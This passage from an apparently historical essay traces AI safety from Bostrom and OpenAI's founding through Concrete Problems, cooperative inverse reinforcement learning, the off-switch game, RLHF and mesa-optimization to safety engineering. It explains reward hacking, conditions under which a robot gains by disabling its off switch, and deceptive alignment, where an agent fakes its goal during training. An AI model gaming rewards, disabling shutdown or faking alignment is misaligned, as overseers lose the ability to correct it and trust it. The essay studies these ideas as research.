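These worries led to funding for safety research, and also to a new company to build the technology. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published *Machine Intelligence, Part 1* on his blog. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

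On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". On 24 June he proposed a lab whose mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". The emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

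OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit on 11 December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and Sutskever as research director. In the announcement, it warned that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and promised that researchers would share their work.

The founders doubted that promise almost at once. Musk circulated an article that argued that if takeoff was fast and a safe machine was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe one first. Sutskever replied on 2 January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI released the exchange in 2024 to defend its conduct against Musk.

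Both sides in the lawsuit picked the emails that helped them, so we can't judge from the emails how much the founders cared about safety compared with beating Google or building their own reputations. The emails show that the founders discussed takeoff speed and the first general AI from the start, in terms close to Bostrom's.

The same argument could lead people in opposite directions. If the first superintelligence will decide the future, you might conclude that everybody should slow down, or that you should build it before someone worse does. Bostrom had warned that a race would tempt developers to skimp on safety, and the founders of OpenAI responded to the danger by entering the race. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board.

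### How much the book caused

FHI welcomed the letter and Musk's donation as attention to research it "had been pushing for so hard", and named Bostrom's book first among its efforts. Later histories often begin with Bostrom too. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), for example, traces AI safety to philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky and describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on the field's direction.

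But the book came out during an AI boom. CRASSH attributed the letter's timing to deep learning, without mentioning Bostrom. It said progress had sped up so much that effects on society that had seemed far away suddenly seemed pressing.

In 2009 AAAI, the main professional society for AI researchers, held a panel on the long-term future of AI, chaired by Selman and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. The panel was mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion, and no large research fund came out of it. Six years later some of the same people helped to start a field, with both chairs on the organising committee for Puerto Rico. Deep learning, Bostrom's book and several donors had arrived between the two meetings. These may help explain the different outcomes, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

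Tallinn, Legg and Musk were all worried about advanced AI before *Superintelligence* came out. Tallinn had been funding AI safety work for years. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, and Google had bought his company in January 2014. Even Musk, who looks like the book's most important convert, told CNBC in June 2014, a few weeks before its publication, that he invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on a technology he thought could turn dangerous.

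Many researchers credit Yudkowsky rather than Bostrom with bringing them into the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of the most prominent ones cite his writing, including his very long Harry Potter fan fiction.

The book still mattered. Deep learning explains why professors and journalists were suddenly interested in AI, but not why some of the new money went to work on the goals of machines that didn't exist yet, rather than to problems with driverless cars and automated hiring. Donors needed an argument for funding that work, and by 2014 they could find it in a book from Oxford University Press and not only in blog posts by a man without a degree. Without the book, there would probably still have been a conference and some grants, but the field would probably have grown more slowly, and Karnofsky might have taken longer to be persuaded.

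### Who the money paid for

The best recent count of the field is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post. It estimates that about 600 people work on technical AI safety and about 500 on related work such as policy and advocacy, counting two half-time workers as one person. The same author had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. If both estimates are right, the total grew by about 40% a year, and the non-technical group grew fivefold in three years.

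These numbers are rough because the author changed the method between the two posts. The new method gives higher figures for earlier years, so the growth was probably somewhat slower than that. For non-technical work, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 489 people at 45 organisations. Such counts also depend on who calls their work AI safety, so an engineer who tests a hospital's diagnostic software for dangerous errors might well not be included.

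Funding has grown too. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has put more than $205 million into its work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. That is about as much each year as it committed from 2015 to 2020 in total. Applications to the MATS programme, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

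Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how people got drawn into this work in a 2024 *First Monday* article. Ahmed described their method on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The researchers began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded effective altruist causes until his exchange collapsed that November. They looked at who received the grants, read what those people wrote and recommended, and interviewed some of them.

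According to the notice for a talk at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, the AI safety community formed and produced its knowledge through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

A student might meet all four. She starts with a reading list, on which Ahmed often found *Superintelligence*. She then visits 80,000 Hours, a careers site run by effective altruists, which recommends working on problems that are important, solvable and neglected, and lists jobs at places like OpenAI and Anthropic. On the forums she finds forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which make everything else look urgent if the dates are soon enough. She also reads other members' research there and posts her own, often without pay. She may then enter a competition, such as the one the Future Fund announced in September 2022. It offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who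 could shift its view of the risk from AI far enough, but the fund collapsed before the contest ended.

Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and a way of deciding what counts as knowledge. Each of the four activities supports the others. Members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas will keep reaching decision-makers. Ahmed and her colleagues think anyone evaluating the community's claims needs to understand how its moral convictions and its claims to knowledge became so closely tied.

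Ahmed found most of her interviewees very earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. Some wore the movement's merchandise but told her they just liked the community. She noticed that many wanted somewhere to discuss these ideas without being laughed at. She also pointed out that 80,000 Hours had told people to work on AI safety partly because it was neglected, which was no longer true.

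Ahmed is plainly a critic: she calls some of the scenarios speculative, and in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* she objects that philanthropists pay to place journalists in newsrooms, where they may spread the community's assumptions. Readers can accept her description of how people join without sharing that view, and members of the community would recognise most of it. A more serious limit is that the study started from the grants of an effective altruist fund, so it was bound to find a community full of effective altruists. It is good evidence that such a community exists and of how it works, but it doesn't show how many of the people who make AI systems safer belong to it.

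### Publishing for one another

People have complained for years that the AI safety community talks mostly to itself. Transformer, a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, made this case at length soon after the foundation changed its name. Researchers who work on existential risk from AI often post their results on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum instead of submitting them to journals. They tend to live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, take money from the same few donors, and have friends and partners at the companies whose models they test. Transformer's sources thought people mostly handled these conflicts of interest in good faith. The worry is that people in such a small group may treat their agreement with each other as evidence that they are right.

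One example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what individual parts of a neural network do. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rarely read or publish in mainstream venues, and so keep reinventing existing methods. Another warning comes from a paper that compares research on scheming by AI systems with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language, in which researchers saw the results they badly wanted to see. The paper treats the risk of scheming as serious and calls for stricter evidence for that reason.

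Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found none with an independent check of its main claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. With only ten papers, the true share of alignment papers with such a check could still be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations properly.

The result is less bad than it sounds. I expect most sciences would score close to zero, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do.

 

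Navaie also judged the papers by himself and did not compare them with a sample from the rest of machine learning. He has registered a larger study with a second reader, which should be more informative.

Defenders of the forums mainly cite their speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Someone who expects AGI within two years doesn't want to spend much of that time waiting for reviewers. Peer reviewers in computer science are also unpaid and overworked, and so many now use ChatGPT to do their reviews that a leading conference has publicly condemned the practice. Researchers across machine learning post their papers online before review, and others have usually read the important ones by the time a conference accepts them.

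Familiarity also saves time in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Hiring this way also leads to a field made up of people who know each other.

Speed is a good reason to publish before review, but it doesn't justify writing only for people who already agree with you, since a researcher can post a paper today and still send it to a conference. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said they were busy, which was the only reason they gave that had much to do with speed. They also told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that nobody wanted to.

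Forums allow quick and detailed criticism, often more than an author gets from two peer reviewers. But the critics are mostly other members. To join the Alignment Forum, you have to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Krueger warned that some established academics who looked at LessWrong concluded that its users were very confident and knew very little. Those academics could have told the users which of their ideas were old and which were wrong, but they had little reason to go back.

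## Turning the problem into machine learning research

Between 2016 and 2019, some safety researchers wrote for the wider machine learning field, restating parts of Bostrom's worry as problems that a student could study with an ordinary computer and a few video games. Each restatement left out some of the original argument, usually the parts that nobody could test yet.

### An office cleaning robot

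The best-known restatement is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five problems. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they had ties to Bostrom's circle. A Future of Life Institute grant partly funded the work of one of them, Christiano, and they thanked Karnofsky, Legg and Sutskever. But they wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that arguments about superintelligence could become speculative and imprecise. The critics they cited for this included Davis, who had reviewed Bostrom's book.

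Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as unintended harmful behaviour that emerges when designers give a machine learning system the wrong objective function, are careless about how it learns, or make some other mistake in building it. An objective function is the formula that a system is trained to maximise, such as the score in a game. They supported work on privacy, fairness and deliberate misuse but treated these as separate subjects.

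They sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it |
| Reward hacking | A trick satisfies the objective but defeats its purpose | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
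| Scalable oversight | Checking what people really want costs too much to do often | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | Trying things out does damage | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The world differs from the training data | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office |

Most of these look like ordinary bugs. If the robot breaks a vase, its designer can add a penalty for breaking vases. But an office also contains laptops, wall sockets and people's lunches, and nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't damage.

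A designer could instead penalise the robot for changing anything. The simplest way is to measure how far the office is from its original state, but then the robot also loses points when people change things, which gives it a reason to stop them from moving their own chairs. A better measure compares the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. That works except in cases such as when the robot is carrying something heavy, because stopping suddenly may cause harm.

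Another idea is to penalise the robot for having too much influence. The best-known measure of influence is based on how precisely an agent controls its surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of influence, because the agent can either press it or not. A robot penalised for being able to break a vase might also break it at once to remove the option. Bostrom's proposal of domesticity had faced the same difficulty of defining a small impact. Researchers could now test definitions on toy robots and see how they failed.

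Reward hacking has several causes. One is that a cleaning robot can't observe whether the office is clean, only whether it sees any mess, so it can earn a reward for seeing no mess by not looking. If the designers reward it for each mess it cleans up, it may make messes. If they notice that clean offices use a lot of bleach and reward the robot for using it, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the extreme case, called wireheading, a machine tampers with the sensor or program that calculates its reward. If a person provides the reward, the machine has a reason to coerce that person.

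Reward hacking closely resembles Bostrom's perverse instantiation, though Amodei and colleagues illustrated it with an office robot rather than a superintelligence. They also reused one of Bostrom's examples, the circuit that turned into a radio. But they left out the fast takeoff, the decisive lead and the single chance to get things right. They noted that designers of the relatively simple systems of 2016 could often correct such faults without much harm. The treacherous turn appears only in a remark that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" tripwires and avoid them.

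Amodei and colleagues added a set of experiments. For instance, a researcher could take a simple control task, show the agent its reward in only 10% of the episodes, and check whether it still learns nearly as fast. Anyone can run that test without accepting Bostrom's arguments. But success gives little evidence about how a machine would behave if it could recognize the test and act so as to pass it. Amodei and colleagues expected the work to be useful against both near and distant risks, which is plausible for the faults they listed and much less certain for deliberate deception. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases and found that the existing frameworks missed important parts of them.

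Reward hacking had become a practical nuisance by 2026. Companies now train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. A model can get full marks by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, much as the robot can by switching off its camera.

*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before this kind of training begins, when a model will start to hack its rewards. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small artificial worlds that DeepMind built in 2017 to test problems like these. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) is about AI systems that do research themselves. All three still cite the 2016 list. Governments also draw up such lists. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus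 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 to set priorities for the field.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell thought the basic mistake was to give a machine a fixed objective, as designers normally do, because the machine then pursues that objective as though it were certainly right. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he proposed that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that it should learn about them from what people do.

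*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gave the mathematical version three years before the book. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants by watching how they behave. If a robot watches a woman make coffee every morning, it can infer that she values coffee. But she wants the robot to help her get coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

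The paper therefore describes a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn her preferences, and she has a reason to teach it.

In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items, in any combination of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would then conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51.

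Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used cases like this to prove that doing a task as an expert would do it alone isn't always the best way to teach it. A robot that assumes people are just doing their work may therefore misread someone who is trying to teach it.

These games are hard to solve because a planner has to consider what the human would do for each set of preferences she might have. With three possible actions and ten possible sets of preferences, there are 3^10, or 59,049, ways to match an action to each set. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a shortcut that exponentially reduced the calculation. It let them solve what they called "non-trivial problems", though these were still far simpler than the problems facing an assistant that has to cope with everything its user might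 want.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" quotes Wiener on the purpose put into the machine and cites Bostrom, continuing the old worry about a badly stated goal. It says much less about how to build a machine that really has the goal of helping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that if people could characterise the correct reward function, they could program it into the machine, which turned out to be a large assumption for machines that learn.

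### The off-switch game

The same four researchers applied this idea to the shutdown problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can go ahead at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the human what it plans to do and wait, so that she can allow the action or switch the robot off.

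Suppose the robot thinks the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead at once is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always knows which case she is in, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot should wait, because if the human presses the off switch, it learns that the action was bad. That gives it a reason to keep the switch working, whereas utility indifference, the earlier proposal, only made a machine indifferent to whether anyone pressed the switch. If the robot were certain that the action was good, it would have no such reason, because waiting for a human who makes no mistakes would be worth exactly as much as going ahead.

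People make mistakes, though. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever case she is in. She then allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is less than one third. If she gets it wrong more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring her. If she presses the button at random, waiting is worth only 2.

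Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't know when to stop it, so the toddler shouldn't be given an off switch. They also used a model of human error in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one version, the human wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, so the robot still defers to the human.

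The more confident a robot is, the less human error it will tolerate. If it thinks the action has a 99% chance of being good, going ahead is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the person's error rate. It will then ignore anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. That is fine if its confidence is justified, but a robot that has learned the wrong thing about what people want will ignore the button in the situation the button was meant for.

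Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They also pointed out that in their game the robot can learn only from the human's decision about the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, gather the information it needs, and then decide for itself.

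Later papers relaxed the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and called the original assumptions about both "typically not realistic". *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the human and the robot don't see the same things. Suppose a robot can see that its plan is worth +10, but everything the human can see suggests that it is worth −2. She will reasonably switch the robot off, so the robot can do better for her by disabling the switch. The paper proves that a robot can have this reason to disable the switch even when the human is perfectly rational. This matters because people will want advanced AI for jobs where it knows more than they do.

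Researchers were still extending the game in late 2025, when *The Oversight Game* treated it as a special case of a longer game in which the machine defers because of the rewards it has learned rather than uncertainty. As far as outsiders can tell, the leading AI companies don't build explicit uncertainty about human preferences into their assistants in the way Russell proposed. They mostly try to train the assistants to accept correction, using a method from a different paper.

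### Teaching by comparison

It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues, mainly from OpenAI and DeepMind, used such comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. They said they were motivated partly by misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems* on it.

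Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. An agent acts in its environment and learns to get as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns from those choices how much reward to predict for any behaviour.

The reward predictor works a bit like chess ratings, which estimate how likely one player is to beat another. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for two clips, then the chance that a person prefers the first is

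P(1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With R₁ = 3 and R₂ = 2, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 73%. If people keep choosing the second clip, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂ until the predictions match their choices. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

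Each comparison took people three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, though the agents never saw the true reward. The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. Human feedback beat the standard method at the racing game Enduro because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing about $25.

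They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons in under an hour. This result best showed what the method was for, since the task had no reward function to compare it with. But the evidence is weaker than for the other tasks, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the backflips from videos.

When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the reward predictor learned only part of what mattered. In the table tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward predictor was itself an objective the agent could hack, so people had to keep correcting it as the agent found new behaviour.

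Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could count as a case of Russell's cooperative game in which the human can only state preferences. They kept the idea that machines should learn what people want, but they didn't make the agent itself uncertain about its goal or give it an incentive to let people switch it off. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added demonstrations by human players, so the agent first imitated people and then used comparisons to improve on their play.

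Language models created a much larger use for the method. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. OpenAI used human comparisons to train models to write better summaries in 2020 and to follow instructions in 2022. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used the same approach. In outline, people write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Other people then compare pairs of the model's answers, a reward predictor learns from their choices, and the model learns to write answers that the predictor scores highly. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suited assistants because people can easily recognise a helpful answer, as they can a backflip, even though helpfulness is hard to define.

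It also made reward hacking common in language models. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment. The model settled on wedding parties as the most positive subject and wrote about one whatever the prompt. Engineers can easily spot that, but a model that learns to write answers that merely sound right is harder to catch, because the people who compare the answers may not notice the difference.

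By 2026 companies routinely trained assistants on human feedback, alongside newer training on tasks that a program can mark. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, call human feedback the field's "most institutionalized form of human engagement" but object that it treats people as a training signal instead of studying what AI does to them. A forum summary of a 2023 survey, *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, said the method "offers new capabilities but faces many old problems". The oldest is probably scalable oversight. A person can compare two backflips in seconds, but comparing two proofs or two programs of a thousand lines each may take days, and better models more often produce work that nobody has time to check.

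### Whether alignment became a product feature

RLHF began as safety research and helped make chatbots commercially successful. Some people in the field thought this had done more harm than good. Two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that RLHF wasn't very important to companies' income at the time, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other quick fixes could deal with the obvious problems.

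A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling. The commenter thought human feedback was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which few people outside the industry had used. By setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, the commenter argued, ChatGPT had perhaps sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. If so, safety researchers had supplied the last step needed to make a dangerous technology commercially successful.

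The $10 billion was only a guess, and the comparison with GPT-3 exaggerates the effect of RLHF, because ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model and a free website that anyone could use. The main reply was that someone else would have done the same thing. Another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would probably have come up with the same technique or something equally good, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3. But Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, so he isn't a very good example of someone who would have got there without safety research.

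The reply is convincing that companies would have adopted something like RLHF eventually, but less convincing about when. If the method brought the race forward by a year, that left a year less to prepare, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much sooner the race came. But Christiano also had reasons for the work that didn't depend on products. He thought the simplest plausible ways to align a powerful system would involve people judging what it does, so researchers needed to get the basic version working before they could study how it fails.

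He also rejected the idea that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. Customers will pay for an assistant that is polite and follows instructions, so companies have a reason to work on that anyway. They have much less reason to find out whether the assistant would behave the same way if it no longer expected anyone to correct it.

### The goal that training produces

Until then, researchers had mainly asked what objective people should train a machine on. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked whether the trained machine would pursue that objective. Bostrom had imagined programmers choosing a final goal and installing it, but in machine learning nobody installs a goal. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, and if the network ends up with a goal of its own,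 that goal is whatever happened to produce good scores.

The paper, which MIRI supported, defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well by some standard represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it keeps water in without searching for anything, but the person who designed it is. Most neural networks of the time were probably more like bottle caps. But training might produce a network that makes plans and picks the best one, and then there would be two optimizers, the training process and the network itself. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they took as the opposite of "meta".

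This splits alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers want. Inner alignment means that the goal the network learns matches the training objective. A cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess has an outer alignment problem, because its designers rewarded the wrong thing.

An inner alignment problem can arise even when designers reward exactly what they want. Suppose an agent is trained to find the door in a maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching it, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would both score perfectly, so the designers could end up with either. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first would go to the door and the second to the chair. Unfamiliar data usually just makes a system perform badly, but the agent that seeks red things would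 still navigate the maze as skilfully as before while heading for the wrong object.

Hubinger and colleagues compared this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced brains with other goals, so some people decide not to have children. They warned that the analogy would fail if examined closely.

Including blue doors in training would rule out one wrong goal, but designers have to rule out every wrong goal that training could reach more easily than the right one. If goals with shorter descriptions are easier to reach, this gets exponentially harder as the intended goal gets more complicated, because there are about a thousand possible goals of 10 bits and about a million of 20 bits. Human values are presumably very complicated.

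More training could also make matters worse. The network may come to understand the training objective without adopting it, and behave well because it expects that training would otherwise change its goal. The paper calls this deceptive alignment and illustrates it with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for going to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can alter it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three, so it does better by acting during training as if its goal were A.

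If training lasted for four of the five runs, the robot would reach B only once whether or not it pretended, so pretending would gain it nothing. The paper gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The network must care about what happens after training next changes it, know what training is selecting for, and expect the threat of change to end. The robot meets all three by assumption. Hubinger and colleagues cautioned that showing these conditions to be possible doesn't show that they are likely, and wrote that the circumstances in which training produces mesa-optimizers at all were "very poorly understood".

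"Risks from Learned Optimization" linked its extreme case, deceptive alignment, to Bostrom's treacherous turn. It added an explanation, missing from Bostrom's account, of how a machine could develop a hidden goal even though its makers rewarded only good behaviour. The weakest part of the argument is an assumption it kept from Bostrom, that the machine would be an agent that searches for ways to achieve a goal. A network might instead learn many habits that don't add up to a goal, and then it would have no hidden goal to pursue once training ended. The paper contains no experiments, because in 2019 nobody had a network that plausibly met all three of its conditions for deceptive alignment.

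Inner alignment remained unsolved in 2026. Researchers still had no reliable way to look inside a large network and identify its goal, if it has one. But they had begun to test language models for unintended goals. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, measures how well different methods find behaviour that researchers have hidden in a model.

Newer work also gives reason to doubt that the two halves of the problem are fully separate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) discusses reward hacking together with emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. If training a model on badly designed tests can change how it behaves elsewhere, then a mistake in the objective can also give the model a bad goal, and fixing the tests afterwards may not remove it.

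## How the approach differed from safety engineering

Engineers were already using the word "safety" when AI researchers took it up. Safety engineers prevent accidents in systems such as aircraft and chemical plants by finding and controlling hazards. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) dates the discipline to around the Second World War, when military operators noticed that many losses came from avoidable flaws in equipment and in the way people had to use it. Bostrom and his readers worried that a machine could be dangerous because it worked well, a problem safety engineers had rarely had to consider.

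### Hazards, fault trees and redundancy

Engineers distinguish a hazard from an accident. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions outside it are bad enough. An overfull tank of acid is a hazard. Whether it hurts anyone depends partly on who is nearby. The designer can't control that, so they concentrate on the acid level.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a system might fail and what would happen next. In fault tree analysis, they start with the disaster and trace it back to its causes. Engineers at Bell Labs devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile.

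Suppose the tank has an automatic shut-off made of a sensor and a valve, and the shut-off fails if either part does. If the sensor fails 6 times in 10,000 and the valve 4 times, the shut-off fails about once in every 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the plant needs it to work. A second, independent shut-off of the same quality makes the tank much safer, because it now overflows only if both fail:

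1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

But a power cut might disable both shut-offs, or the same technician might have set both sensors wrongly. If whatever makes one shut-off fail always makes the other fail too, the pair fails once in 1,000 demands, as often as a single shut-off would.

Engineers call this common-cause failure, and they have included it in their calculations since the 1970s. One simple method uses β for the share of a barrier's failures that come from shared causes. If each barrier fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is about

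((1 − β) × q)² + β × q

With q at 1/1,000 and β at 10%, this comes to about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure for independent barriers. Even if β is 1%, shared causes account for about nine tenths of the remaining risk. Engineers therefore try to make the barriers different. One shut-off might run on electricity and the other on a mechanical float, with separate suppliers and maintenance crews.

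### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that more barriers would always help. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however careful the staff are, because their parts affect one another in ways nobody expects and staff have too little time to work out what is happening.

Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The main feedwater pumps stopped, somebody had left the valves for the backup pumps closed, and a relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water.

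Safety devices can cause accidents too. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added as a precaution came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow concluded that people should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Bo and colleagues list his book among the safety engineering works to which AI safety and AI ethics can trace their history.

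Leveson also thinks accidents come from interactions, but she is more hopeful about controlling them. She treats safety as a property of the whole system of machines, people and organisations, so a perfectly reliable part can still be unsafe. A standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999. Investigators thought its sensors had probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding, and that the software had treated this as a touchdown and stopped the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres up. This could have happened without any part breaking. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes Leveson's finding that nearly all serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors.

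Her own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses analysts want to prevent rather than from failure rates. Analysts list those losses, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, from the software up to managers and regulators. For each controller, they ask whether it could take a harmful action, fail to take a necessary one, or act at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time. They turn the answers into constraints and make someone responsible for enforcing each one. For the lander, one constraint would be that the software must never stop the engines because of a signal it received before the lander was near the ground.

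### A whole system or a single agent

The lander's software and Bostrom's machine that paralyses our faces to make us smile both correctly carry out a bad specification. Neither Leveson nor Bostrom would trust an inspection that only checked whether the parts worked. But Bostrom's machine, unlike the lander's software, can search for other ways to meet its specification, so it may find harmful plans that its designers never thought of and ways around their safeguards.

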